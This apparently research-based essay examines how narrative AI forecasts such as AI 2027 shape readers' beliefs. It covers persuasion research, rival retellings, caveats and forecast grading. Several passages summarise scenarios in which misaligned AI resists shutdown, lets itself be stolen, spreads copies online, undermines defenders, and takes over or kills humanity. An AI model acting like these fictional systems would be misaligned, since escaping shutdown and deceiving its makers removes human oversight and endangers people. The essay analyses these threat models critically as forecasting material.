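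Fewer objections probably can't explain all of this. Ratcliff and Sun also combined 63 results on how engagement with a story relates to resistance, and found a correlation of −0.13. If absorption changed beliefs only by reducing resistance, its correlation with belief would equal its correlation with resistance multiplied by the correlation between resistance and belief. Since no correlation can be larger than 1, the product could not exceed 0.13, well short of 0.32. This is only a rough argument, because the figures come from different sets of studies and questionnaires measure resistance imperfectly. But it suggests that a reader who raises plenty of objections counters only part of a story's influence.

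Averages also hide large differences between audiences. Xu and colleagues gave the same two texts about childcare policy to three groups of Americans: 1,747 adults from a national panel, 297 state legislators, and 500 people from an online recruitment site. One text told the story of two working parents struggling to find affordable care. The other made the same case without characters or a plot. The story produced more counterarguing than the plain text among the panel and the legislators, but not in the online group. It also absorbed the panel less than the plain text did, but absorbed the online group more.

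On the panel, the story still increased support among people who had opposed the policies. Among the legislators it backfired, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed the policies. The number of objections a text provokes therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will persuade.

### Does absorption cause belief?

The 0.32 correlation could exist even if absorption had no effect on beliefs, because people may get absorbed in stories that already seem right to them. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* reports a study of 152 students who read about a gay man's reunion with his college fraternity. Students who found the story more realistic were more absorbed, as were those with relevant knowledge or experience. Similarly, someone who already expects rapid AI progress may get absorbed in *AI 2027* because they find it realistic.

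Most studies measure absorption and counterarguing in the same questionnaire, so they can't show which came first, as Xu and colleagues point out. Green and Brock's scale also includes the statement that the events in the story "have changed my life", which comes close to asking readers whether the story influenced them.

In a side study of 50 students, Green and Brock found that beliefs recorded five to nine weeks earlier did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how much some beliefs changed. This makes it less likely that prior agreement fully explains the link between absorption and belief. Some other cause, such as finding the story realistic, could still increase both.

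To get better evidence, researchers need to change how absorbed readers are and see whether their beliefs change too. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) list several failed attempts in *Empowering Stories*. In some, the instructions didn't change absorption, and in others absorption changed without a matching change in persuasion. In their own, more successful experiment, people read reviews before a story about a strong protagonist. The reviews affected absorption and identification with the protagonist, and through these, how much control people felt over their own lives. But a review might also change how seriously someone takes a story, so absorption may not explain the whole effect.

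### Stories compared with plain facts

A probability is a belief about the world, and stories don't seem to change such beliefs more than other messages do. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories changed intentions more. Oschatz and Marker combined 14 studies that tested people both immediately and later. At both times, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, but there was no difference for beliefs.

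*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis of film, television and radio stories. It analysed 77 experimental comparisons with more than 24,000 participants, found in a search that ended in 2020. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved beliefs by about 0.32 standard deviations and attitudes by about 0.28, and effects measured later were about as large as immediate ones. But in the 14 comparisons with a non-narrative message of equivalent content, stories had no statistically significant advantage. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that more people choose to watch or listen to them.

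Online arguments show a similar pattern. On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses of the forum, neither of which found a strong correlation between telling a story and changing someone's mind. But the typical comment is only about 60 words long, which gives readers little time to become absorbed.

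Some stories have no measurable effect on beliefs. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (*These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, 2018) showed people a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* in which a secret elite plots to take over the world. In two studies with 78 and 166 participants, those who answered questions after the episode believed in conspiracies no more than those who answered before it. People already inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, and in the second study this was because they found it more plausible and consistent. Opinions about conspiracies may be too settled for one episode to change. Many readers of AI scenarios probably have less fixed views about superintelligence, so the result may not apply to them.

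Plausibility bias doesn't depend on absorption either. The forecasters in Istanbul made their conjunction errors after reading a single sentence about Poland. A scenario rewritten as a dry list of events might not absorb anyone, but it could still seem more probable than it should because the events would fit together just as well.

### Labels, warnings and interruptions

Telling readers that a story is made up is the simplest protection, and it has had little effect in experiments. Green and Brock presented "Murder at the Mall" to some students as a newspaper report and to others as a short story, and in one experiment to a third group as a doctor's dream. The label did not consistently affect absorption or beliefs. Many students forgot it, so in the fourth experiment each student had to confirm before reading whether the story was fact or fiction. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards,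 and the label still had no effect.

In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar told some of their 186 participants that a story was fake. The story still influenced them more than an unrelated story did, but less than when it was called fiction. The difference seems to have arisen because readers who thought the story was fiction became more absorbed in it.

More specific disclaimers have also failed. Green and Appel describe a 1999 experiment in which readers of a story about a school dropout learned that the case was not typical. The story still affected their beliefs about why students drop out. The disclaimer resembles a statement that an AI scenario shows only one possible future. In a 2011 study, people read a story and then learned that it was false, either by accident or because the author had lied. They thought less of the dishonest author, but their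 beliefs had still moved towards the story.

A reader can therefore know that a story is invented and still be influenced by it. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) argues that research on protections against misinformation focuses too much on whether people recognise false information and too little on whether it persuades them. Researchers testing a disclaimer on a scenario should likewise ask readers for probabilities, as well as whether they understood that the story was speculative.

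Warnings before a story may work better, but not necessarily by producing objections. In *Affective Resistance To Narrative Persuasion*, Appel warned people that the story-based commercials they were about to see were manipulative. The warning made the commercials seem cornier and less absorbing, which made people less favourable towards them. Counterarguing played no part in this effect. Such a warning could make someone dislike a scenario without helping them find its weakest step.

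Warnings can also alter opinions before any message arrives. Wood and Quinn (2003, *Forewarned and forearmed*) ran separate meta-analyses of attitudes measured before and after the message that people had been warned about. One motive they discuss is making a good impression, which may lead people to adopt moderate views. A reader who becomes more cautious after a warning has therefore not necessarily examined the forecast.

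General warnings about accuracy seem weak too. In a 2006 experiment that Green and Appel describe, readers knew that a story might contain mistakes, such as a character calling St. Petersburg the capital of Russia. They still repeated some of the mistakes in a later general knowledge test.

Interruptions reliably reduce absorption, but they can also use up the attention readers need to object. In a 2012 study, people watched a video while they could hear other participants' videos and unrelated messages appeared on the screen. Green and Appel report that this made them less absorbed, but Isberner and colleagues list the same study among those where persuasion did not fall correspondingly. These studies did not test interruptions in which the reader pauses to judge the last event in a story.

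Asking readers to look for false notes is more promising in principle because it gives them a specific task, much as asking people to consider the opposite worked better than asking them to be fair. But Green and Brock used it only to measure doubt, and its weakness is that absorbed readers found fewer false notes.

### When to ask for objections

If absorption does suppress objections, techniques that rely on readers objecting should work better before or after reading than during it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave the same prompt at all three times.

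The most useful step is probably to write down a probability for the headline outcome, and two or three ways it could fail to happen, before the story can influence these answers. If a reader gives superintelligence by 2035 a 30% chance before reading a scenario and 45% afterward, they can then check whether new evidence or a route they had overlooked justifies the extra 15 points.

After reading, people no longer have to divide their attention between the plot and their objections, but the effects of absorption may linger. Green and Brock's students looked for false notes after finishing, with the text in front of them, and the absorbed ones still found fewer. Waiting is unlikely to be enough, because Rahmani and colleagues found little sign of effects fading. People also keep thinking about a story after it ends, and Green and Appel cite research in which memories that seemed to confirm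 a story helped explain its effect on beliefs. Readers who have just finished a scenario therefore need a specific task, such as a premortem or a count of imagined futures, as well as time to reflect.

A long scenario may take hours to read, and a reader who saves every objection for the end will forget some. As a compromise, the reader can mark anything doubtful and come back to it later, which barely interrupts the story. Longer pauses to estimate probabilities probably work best where the tension drops, such as at the end of a chapter, since a 2017 study of film excerpts found that viewers' attention was most focused at the suspenseful moments.

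## Does a rival retelling weaken the original story?

A rival retelling can show that a story's ending depends on an assumption the reader doubts. It is less clear how much retellings change readers' estimates, because the experiments on counter-stories come from other fields and mostly measured hostility or belief in false claims. The method is still appealing for readers too absorbed in a scenario to think of objections, because they may be able to follow a second scenario in which those objections prove correct.

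### Changing one assumption

In a red-team retelling, a critic keeps the scenario's starting point, changes one contested assumption, and works out what would happen next. A critic who thinks "a rival company might catch up" has to decide when it catches up, how the leader responds and whether the government steps in, and these events have to be consistent with each other. A list of objections needs neither this detail nor this consistency, so a retelling is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy.

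A retelling can be useful even if the reader doubts its details. Suppose a scenario begins with one company far ahead of its rivals and ends with AI taking control. A reader gives the company's lead a 50% chance, and takeover a 40% chance if the lead exists. The reader has never pictured a close race and uses 40% for that case too, so the total is 40%. A retelling then persuades the reader that takeover is only 20% likely in a close race. The total falls to 30% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20%). If the reader had been 90% sure of the lead, the total would fall only to 38%.

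The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows this design closely. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and its AI, Agent-4, whose goals conflict with its makers', resists being shut down. The 2027 date stays the same because changing too many things at once "would muddy the analysis".

In the new story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the copy allies with China's leading AI. OpenBrain's two rivals merge. The American government has the merged company's AI and Agent-4 test each other, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Copies of Agent-4 survive elsewhere, spread online and offer to help other governments.

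Readers of *AI 2027* had already raised both points as objections. Max Harms doubted that a single company would lead. According to the AI Futures Project, Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 let OpenBrain lock its shared memory without fighting back. A list would present these as separate doubts, but in the retelling they affect each other, because the government can give up Agent-4 more easily when another company has a strong AI.

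However, the writers also made alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and AI more persuasive. A reader can't tell how much of the new story comes from the closer race and how much from these smaller changes. Separating the effects of even the two main changes would take two more stories, each with only one of those changes.

### Buterin's better-defended world

Most critics of *AI 2027* questioned its dates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expected slower progress, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he set the dates aside and objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. In the version of the story that ends in disaster, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone by releasing a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons.

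Buterin thought that a world with such advanced technology could make this attack much harder. Cleaner air might reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If one person could otherwise infect about 15 others, as with measles, each case would then lead to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak would die out. But errors in the same direction compound here too. If each of the three factors is 20% too high, the true combined factor is about 10, and the outbreak keeps growing.

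Buterin made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use bug-finding AI to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and people could have personal AI systems that warn them of manipulation. These defences would not have to work perfectly, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

Buterin did not turn these arguments into a full story. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, challenged him to write one in about three to five pages, including where events diverge and why the misaligned AIs fail to take over. Kokotajlo predicted Buterin would run into problems. For example, somebody has to build the AI that protects people from manipulation. If nobody can build it until 2028, OpenBrain's AI may by then already be undermining anyone who tries.

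The exchange brought out an assumption that, as far as Kokotajlo remembered, *AI 2027* neither stated nor ruled out. He imagined the leading AI companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that nearly all new technology, including any defences, would come from misaligned AIs. A reader estimating the probability of the exact path should therefore include this assumption as a step.

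Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be less "clean", perhaps a messy war instead of one sudden attack, but he thought humanity's position would still be grim. Buterin's argument is therefore strong evidence against the attack as written, but it applies to AI takeover in general only if defenders have capable AI they can trust.

Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested that human experts could draw up their own list of defensive projects and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that OpenBrain's employees could agree on whether such an omission was sinister or just reflected different priorities.

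A reader, shanzson, wrote a version inspired by Buterin (*Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*), but success or failure at writing a convincing alternative is weak evidence about the original story. A critic who gets stuck may know too little about disease or computer security, and a skilled writer can make an unlikely future sound natural.

### Objecting line by line

*Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the more usual approach of going through the scenario by date. One of its core disagreements is with the scenario's claim that AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. The critic thinks organisation and management limit software companies more than coding speed does, and asks why the gain is not closer to 10%. A smaller objection is that an escaped AI would find few servers powerful enough to run it, though the critic says this hardly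 affects the scenario.

This approach covers far more of the scenario's exact path than Buterin's response does, but it doesn't trace how changing one step would affect later ones. In the scenario, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully to its research by June 2027. The critic finds this fairly plausible but would place it decades later. That delay would change almost everything that follows, yet the critic still asks whether the White House could set up a committee within a month in October 2027. Someone writing a retelling would have to move the committee to a later date or drop it.

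A line-by-line critique can help someone choose what to change in a retelling. This critic considers most of the story a realistic extension of what came before and sees science-fiction technology introduced at only three or four points. Changing one of those points would probably test the scenario better than changing the committee.

### Real events are less smooth

Harms thinks *AI 2027* is too smooth because its writers kept choosing the most plausible next event. Real history also includes wars, terrorist attacks, scandals and sudden policy changes. Any particular shock may be unlikely, but it would be surprising if none occurred. Harms also thinks shocks can slow AI progress more than they can speed it up.

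In a retelling called *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a writer named Yitzi included a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests. Together they delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, until the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that if each shock has a 30% chance, none belongs in a story made up of the likeliest events, even though at least one will probably happen. If the three shocks are independent, the probabilities are:

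| Number of shocks | Possible combinations | Chance of each combination | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 34% | 34% |
| One | 3 | 15% | 44% |
| Two | 3 | 6% | 19% |
| All three | 1 | 3% | 3% |

The story without shocks is the most likely single story, but there is a 66% chance that it is wrong. Yitzi's story, which includes all three shocks, is the least likely, at 3%. That figure is probably too low because the shocks would not be independent. A war over Taiwan, for example, could easily cause a market crash. A reader can accept Yitzi's broader point that many different events could cause a delay without believing that all three will happen.

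A retelling does not always make the headline outcome less likely. Harms expects a closer race between companies, worse security and more public confusion than in *AI 2027*, but still thinks the most likely course is that humanity loses control, mostly in 2028. *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off in mid-2026, also describes a more chaotic future. If a retelling reaches the same outcome by a different route, a reader may reasonably become less confident in the exact route and more confident in the outcome.

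### Prizes, bets and scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offers $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing its mind about a forecast so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. The largest prize gives critics a reason to put in the extra work of writing a full retelling. But a scenario can be well written and wrong, and someone who expects nothing dramatic to happen has less material for a story.

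Bets reward accuracy more directly. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the project's $100 that, by April 2028, *AI 2027* will have proved less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. At those odds, the project needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even, so accepting the bet required little confidence in the scenario. The project also asked for conditional bets, such as bets on what will happen if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. These could test the links between a story's steps, but only if the condition comes true.

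The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies a similar test to policies. It recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, while repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interests. For example, someone who wants the government to retrain workers replaced by AI has to say which jobs those workers will move to and how long it will be before AI can do those jobs too. If the writer cannot produce a plausible success story, the proposal may have a serious weakness.

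The project's writers found such a weakness in their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This made the plan more consistent, but its exact path now required one more event.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a full plan in this form, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The detail made it easier to criticise. One reader pointed out that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, although voters dislike the companies and might support a takeover. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the project for exposing its plan to criticism, then argues that the plan's weakest part is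 people's conduct, not technology.

The project acknowledges that passing this test is only a minimum requirement, and that writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over. They may also overestimate the probability of events they have spent a long time imagining.

### Counter-stories in other fields

Researchers have tested counter-stories against narratives that encourage hostility or violence. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies. In 11 randomised trials, the interventions reduced risk factors such as hostility and perceived threat by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. This means the average person who received an intervention would score lower on these risk factors than about 65% of the control group. But seven studies that measured the same people before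 and after the intervention found no significant change overall. The review also found little evidence of any effect on support for violence or the intention to commit it.

Many of these interventions showed admirable members of a disliked group and did not retell the same events. Three trials came closest to a rival retelling, using a documentary trailer about non-violent Palestinian resistance to challenge the idea that Palestinians are violent. They reduced the risk factors by 0.39 standard deviations. Another intervention, which showed film and television clips of Muslims helping Americans, partly backfired. Viewers saw Muslims as less of a physical threat but stigmatised them more, by 1.68 standard deviations. A retelling of an AI scenario could also have mixed effects, for example by making a reader less afraid of one company but more convinced that a race is inevitable.

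Research on correcting false information bears more directly on belief. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, call the evidence on corrections told as stories inconclusive. Experiments that found no benefit often used short messages, which give people little chance to become absorbed. Those that found a benefit often compared a story with no correction at all, so the benefit may have come from the facts in the story rather than the storytelling.

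The evidence is better for giving people an alternative explanation. Lee and Albarracín say that people often prefer a complete but wrong account of events to one with a gap in it. A correction therefore works better if it explains what happened instead. This favours a retelling over a list of objections, which can leave a gap in the story.

But corrections usually concern past events, where a true account can fill the gap, whereas no such account of 2030 exists. A reader who is satisfied only when the gap is filled may accept the retelling because it is complete, through the same plausibility bias that affected their view of the original.

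### Replacing one detailed story with another

Suppose the original scenario has a 2% chance of happening exactly as described, and the retelling has a 3% chance. A reader who treats them as the only two possible futures might give them 40% and 60%. Those figures have the right ratio, but they ignore the 95% chance that events follow neither path.

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that anchoring, or staying too close to a first estimate, is more likely when people plan around a single scenario. A second story may therefore help, as long as the reader doesn't treat the two as the only possibilities. The AI Futures Project's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branching points. A reader with less time can write down how much the assumption changed in the retelling affects the headline outcome, and give no extra weight to the other details.

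A retelling can also make the parts it leaves unchanged seem more certain. Lee and Albarracín describe research in which people who saw a correction to part of a statement sometimes inferred that the rest was accurate. Buterin accepted fast AI progress only for the sake of argument, but a reader could easily conclude that even a critic expects it. The retelling with three close competitors also keeps the 2027 date, although its writers say that 2027 is not their median forecast for superhuman AI. Retellings that keep the date provide no evidence that it is right, however many there are.

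## How do published AI scenarios state their own uncertainty?

Published AI scenarios usually state their uncertainty, but often where few readers look. *AI 2027* has the year in its title and explains in a footnote that 2027 was not its authors' median forecast. Other scenarios use branching endings, lists of assumptions, stated odds and labels such as "recommendation, not a prediction".

The table compares four publications. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a European think tank, and *AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence.

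| Scenario | How the authors limit their claims | Where readers find this |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021) | The story stops before AGI | The end of the story |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | One of many possible futures | Foreword |
| | Two endings | A fork late in the story |
| | 2027 is the most likely year, not the median | Footnote, and the foreword since November 2025 |
| | Ranges of dates, and rival guesses about the AI's goals | Supplements |
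| CFG's five scenarios (2025) | Assumptions behind each scenario | Before each story |
| | "Not predictive" | Methodology page |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | "A recommendation, not a prediction" | Launch post |
| | Odds that governments adopt the plan | Supplement and interviews |

### Endings, assumptions and invented names

The simplest way for a scenario to avoid overclaiming is to stop early. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* follows a single timeline to 2026. His median date for AGI was then about 2029, and he had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but he later wrote that he "chickened out". Ending in 2026 made the scenario easier to defend but left out the events readers most want to know about.

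*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, which its authors thought more likely, AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading company pauses briefly, fixes its AI and keeps control. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

For the second ending, the authors tried to write a happy outcome that would still work if solving alignment took longer than a pause of two or three months, but they could not find one that seemed realistic. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should expect to.

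But the two endings split only after a vote in late 2027, when AI has already overtaken human researchers. They show readers that the outcome was uncertain, but not how uncertain the date was.

CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios that differ from the beginning, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off, and each has two endings. Each scenario opens with its assumptions, so readers can check them before they get absorbed in the story. The plateau scenario assumes that extra computing power brings little improvement once models have used up the good data on the internet. It describes progress as having levelled off by late 2026, but progress has actually sped up, so a reader can now set that scenario aside.

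CFG's ten endings are not equally likely, so a reader who finds one AI takeover among them should not give takeover a 10% chance. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI would automate AI research, which can be answered in 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. It left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers.

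That takeover ending, "Loss of control", uses branching well. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations. In one continuation, they keep acting largely for human welfare. In the other, small drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours in early 2032, and people discover that most of the AI systems were never aligned. Both endings follow from the same history, so the reader can see that the outcome depends on whether the systems are aligned, but not how likely each ending is.

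Invented company names also limit what a scenario claims. *AI 2027* uses "OpenBrain" to avoid singling out a real company, and CFG used names such as "FrontierAI". By the conjunction rule, "a leading American company automates its research" is at least as probable as the same claim about one named company. But both publications still name real countries, and China's theft of OpenBrain's model is as specific as any other step.

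Some labels are about official endorsement rather than probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) opens with the line "This is not a statement of policy," which tells readers whether the British government endorses the contents. The foreword covers uncertainty separately.

### A recommendation that contains predictions

When the AI Futures Project launched *AI 2040: Plan A*, it called the plan a recommendation but also "plausible enough to aim for". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, its authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if the plan is followed, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. These figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

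The business blogger Hamamoto (2026) reports slightly lower odds of 3% to 15% in *What Is AI 2040?*, citing one of the plan's supplements. The wider range may partly reflect the words "or something like it". In the same supplement, five of the authors gave a race at nearly full speed a 25% to 50% chance, the highest of any course they considered.

Low odds count against a plan less than they count against a forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right for it to work. On reflection, he decided that the problem was simply hard. A plan with a 10% chance of adoption may still be the best one available, but a forecaster should expect an event with a 10% chance not to happen.

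The bigger problem is that one label covers many different kinds of event. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government makes only good decisions because the authors wrote it that way, while other countries have to behave believably. So the American offer of a deal is a recommendation, China's acceptance is closer to a prediction, and the huge economic growth that follows is a prediction of what would happen if the plan went ahead.

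Other events are there only to make the story work. Alexander says that the plan places the start of the intelligence explosion in 2040, soon after governments hand some of their powers to AI, "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AI systems of that time needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long. So the year in the title, when superintelligence arrives, is one of the least firm details in the plan.

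The blogger Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many readers could not tell the plan's aims from its predictions. Richard Ngo, who had criticised drafts of the plan, made this complaint in the essay *Selective Optimism* and suggested removing the dates so that people would discuss the details. Zvi disagreed because he expected critics to complain just as loudly about a plan without dates. One of the plan's authors pointed readers to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Labelling the events as hopeful or realistic in the story itself would have helped more people, including those who read only the story.

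### Why *AI 2027* takes place in 2027

The year in the title of *AI 2027* began as Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, the year by which he thought it was 50% likely. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024 and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's own median was 2031 by the time the scenario came out.

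The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and because changing the story would have been a lot of work. On launch day, Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would probably go more slowly.

The mode and the median can differ by years because AI forecasts are usually lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could take decades. The numbers in this example are invented:

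| When AGI arrives | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 17% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 11% | 46% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% |
| After 2030, or never | 45% | 100% |

If no later year has more than a 9% chance, the mode is 2027. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 83% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. If the forecaster publishes the mode one year and the median the next, readers will see a three-year delay even though the forecast has not changed.

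The footnote about this is in the second sentence of the foreword, where the authors call the scenario their "best guess". Kokotajlo also mentioned the difference on social media and to a journalist, and did not expect people to make so much of the date. But the AI Futures Project described the story both as one of many possible futures and as an attempt at "predictive accuracy", and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was a "scenario forecast". A reader could reasonably conclude from this wording that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

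### What the newspapers compared

People soon repeated the year without the footnote. Introducing Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, the host said the forecast suggested that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The host kept the hedge "may" but left out the later medians. Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped focus attention on the date, more than the team had expected.

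On 22 November 2025, the project added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that nobody on the team knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their mode, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". In December the project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predictions.

The AI Futures Project published its correction in January 2026. It said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all compared the old mode with the new model's results for median settings, and that the Washington Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. All four had attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's estimates by default. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc had implied that the authors were once confident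 about 2027.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but these comparisons exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years, but counting from the 2027 in the title makes it three to four. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035. Anyone who mistook the 2035 date for Kokotajlo's and compared it with the title would find a delay of at least seven years.

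The project accepted some of the blame, admitting it had not prominently reported its old medians or new mode. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default.

Moving caveats from the footnotes to the front page isn't always enough to prevent mistakes, though it helps reach people who know a scenario mainly by its title. The new paragraph was already in the foreword when newspapers wrote about the December model, and they still made the mistake. One likely reason is that the paragraph gave no year for the medians. A journalist who wanted to show how the forecast had changed needed an old number, and 2027 was the easiest to find. If so, a caveat should include the figure that people will want to quote.

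That reading is plausible, but it rests on one episode, and no one has tested it by randomly giving journalists either the original or a version with the medians on the front page. The correction lists articles containing mistakes, so it is not evidence of how many reporters understood the footnote. Some reporters may have worked from other news stories without opening the scenario, and a dramatic delay makes a better headline than a modest one. Either factor could have led to the same mistakes wherever the caveat appeared.

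### Marcus's eight longshots

The best-known attack on the scenario's probability came from Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called it a "house of improbable longshots", such as reliable AI agents, new ways for AI to remember and reason, and particular political decisions. Suppose there are eight of these, he wrote, each with a 5% chance and independent of the others. The probability of all eight is then

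0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about 1 in 26 billion. Marcus considered 5% generous and concluded that the chance of the story's darker ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

Marcus is right that the exact path is very unlikely, but his figure depends almost entirely on the 5% he assigns to each step. At 50% per step, the probability of the whole path would be 1 in 256, and at 80% it would be 17%. Marcus also assumed for simplicity that the steps are independent, but an AI that can do most programming makes faster AI research more likely. Treating dependent steps as independent is how the multiple-stage fallacy produces very low numbers.

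He also treats lateness inconsistently. He writes that a late step delays everything after it, but in the calculation he counts a late step as a complete failure. A reader who expects all eight events by 2035 instead of 2030 would therefore get a product close to zero, although the same headline outcome would have arrived five years later. Marcus himself would not promise that AGI was more than ten years away.

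Marcus's complaint about where the scenario puts its uncertainty is stronger. He found a "thoughtful" but hidden appendix in which all three forecasts allowed for superhuman coding to arrive much later, possibly after 2050. Only one gave it a 50% chance by 2027. The story moves from one dated breakthrough to the next without showing those ranges. Marcus also noticed that the story switches to politics at technically difficult points. For instance, it describes the president being briefed on a new AI instead of explaining how that AI works. This keeps the plot moving and gives the reader less reason to ask whether the step is likely.

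Lifland answered this kind of objection on AXRP. He said the team tried to choose what it thought most likely for the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. It then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely, because any real future will also contain many unlikely details. For example, the team had to give its AI specific goals, and Lifland remembered putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%.

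This is a good defence of the details, but the odds of the main points still need separate estimates. In the race ending, the AI kills almost everyone, yet Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and he thought many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Someone who reads only the story could easily think the authors saw extinction as the near-certain result of losing control.

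### How the forecast has held up

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for people to check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on a well-known programming test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the scenario's forecast of 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

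The scenario, published in April 2025, has the transition from automated programming to superintelligence take up 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

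The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged it. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produced 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which lessens the concern that they graded themselves generously, and published their judgements in a spreadsheet. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. These grades cover only the early, more ordinary part of the story, so they are not evidence about whether an AI would later deceive its makers or take over.

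In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the real pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They also gave dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. The dates assume companies go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
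|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

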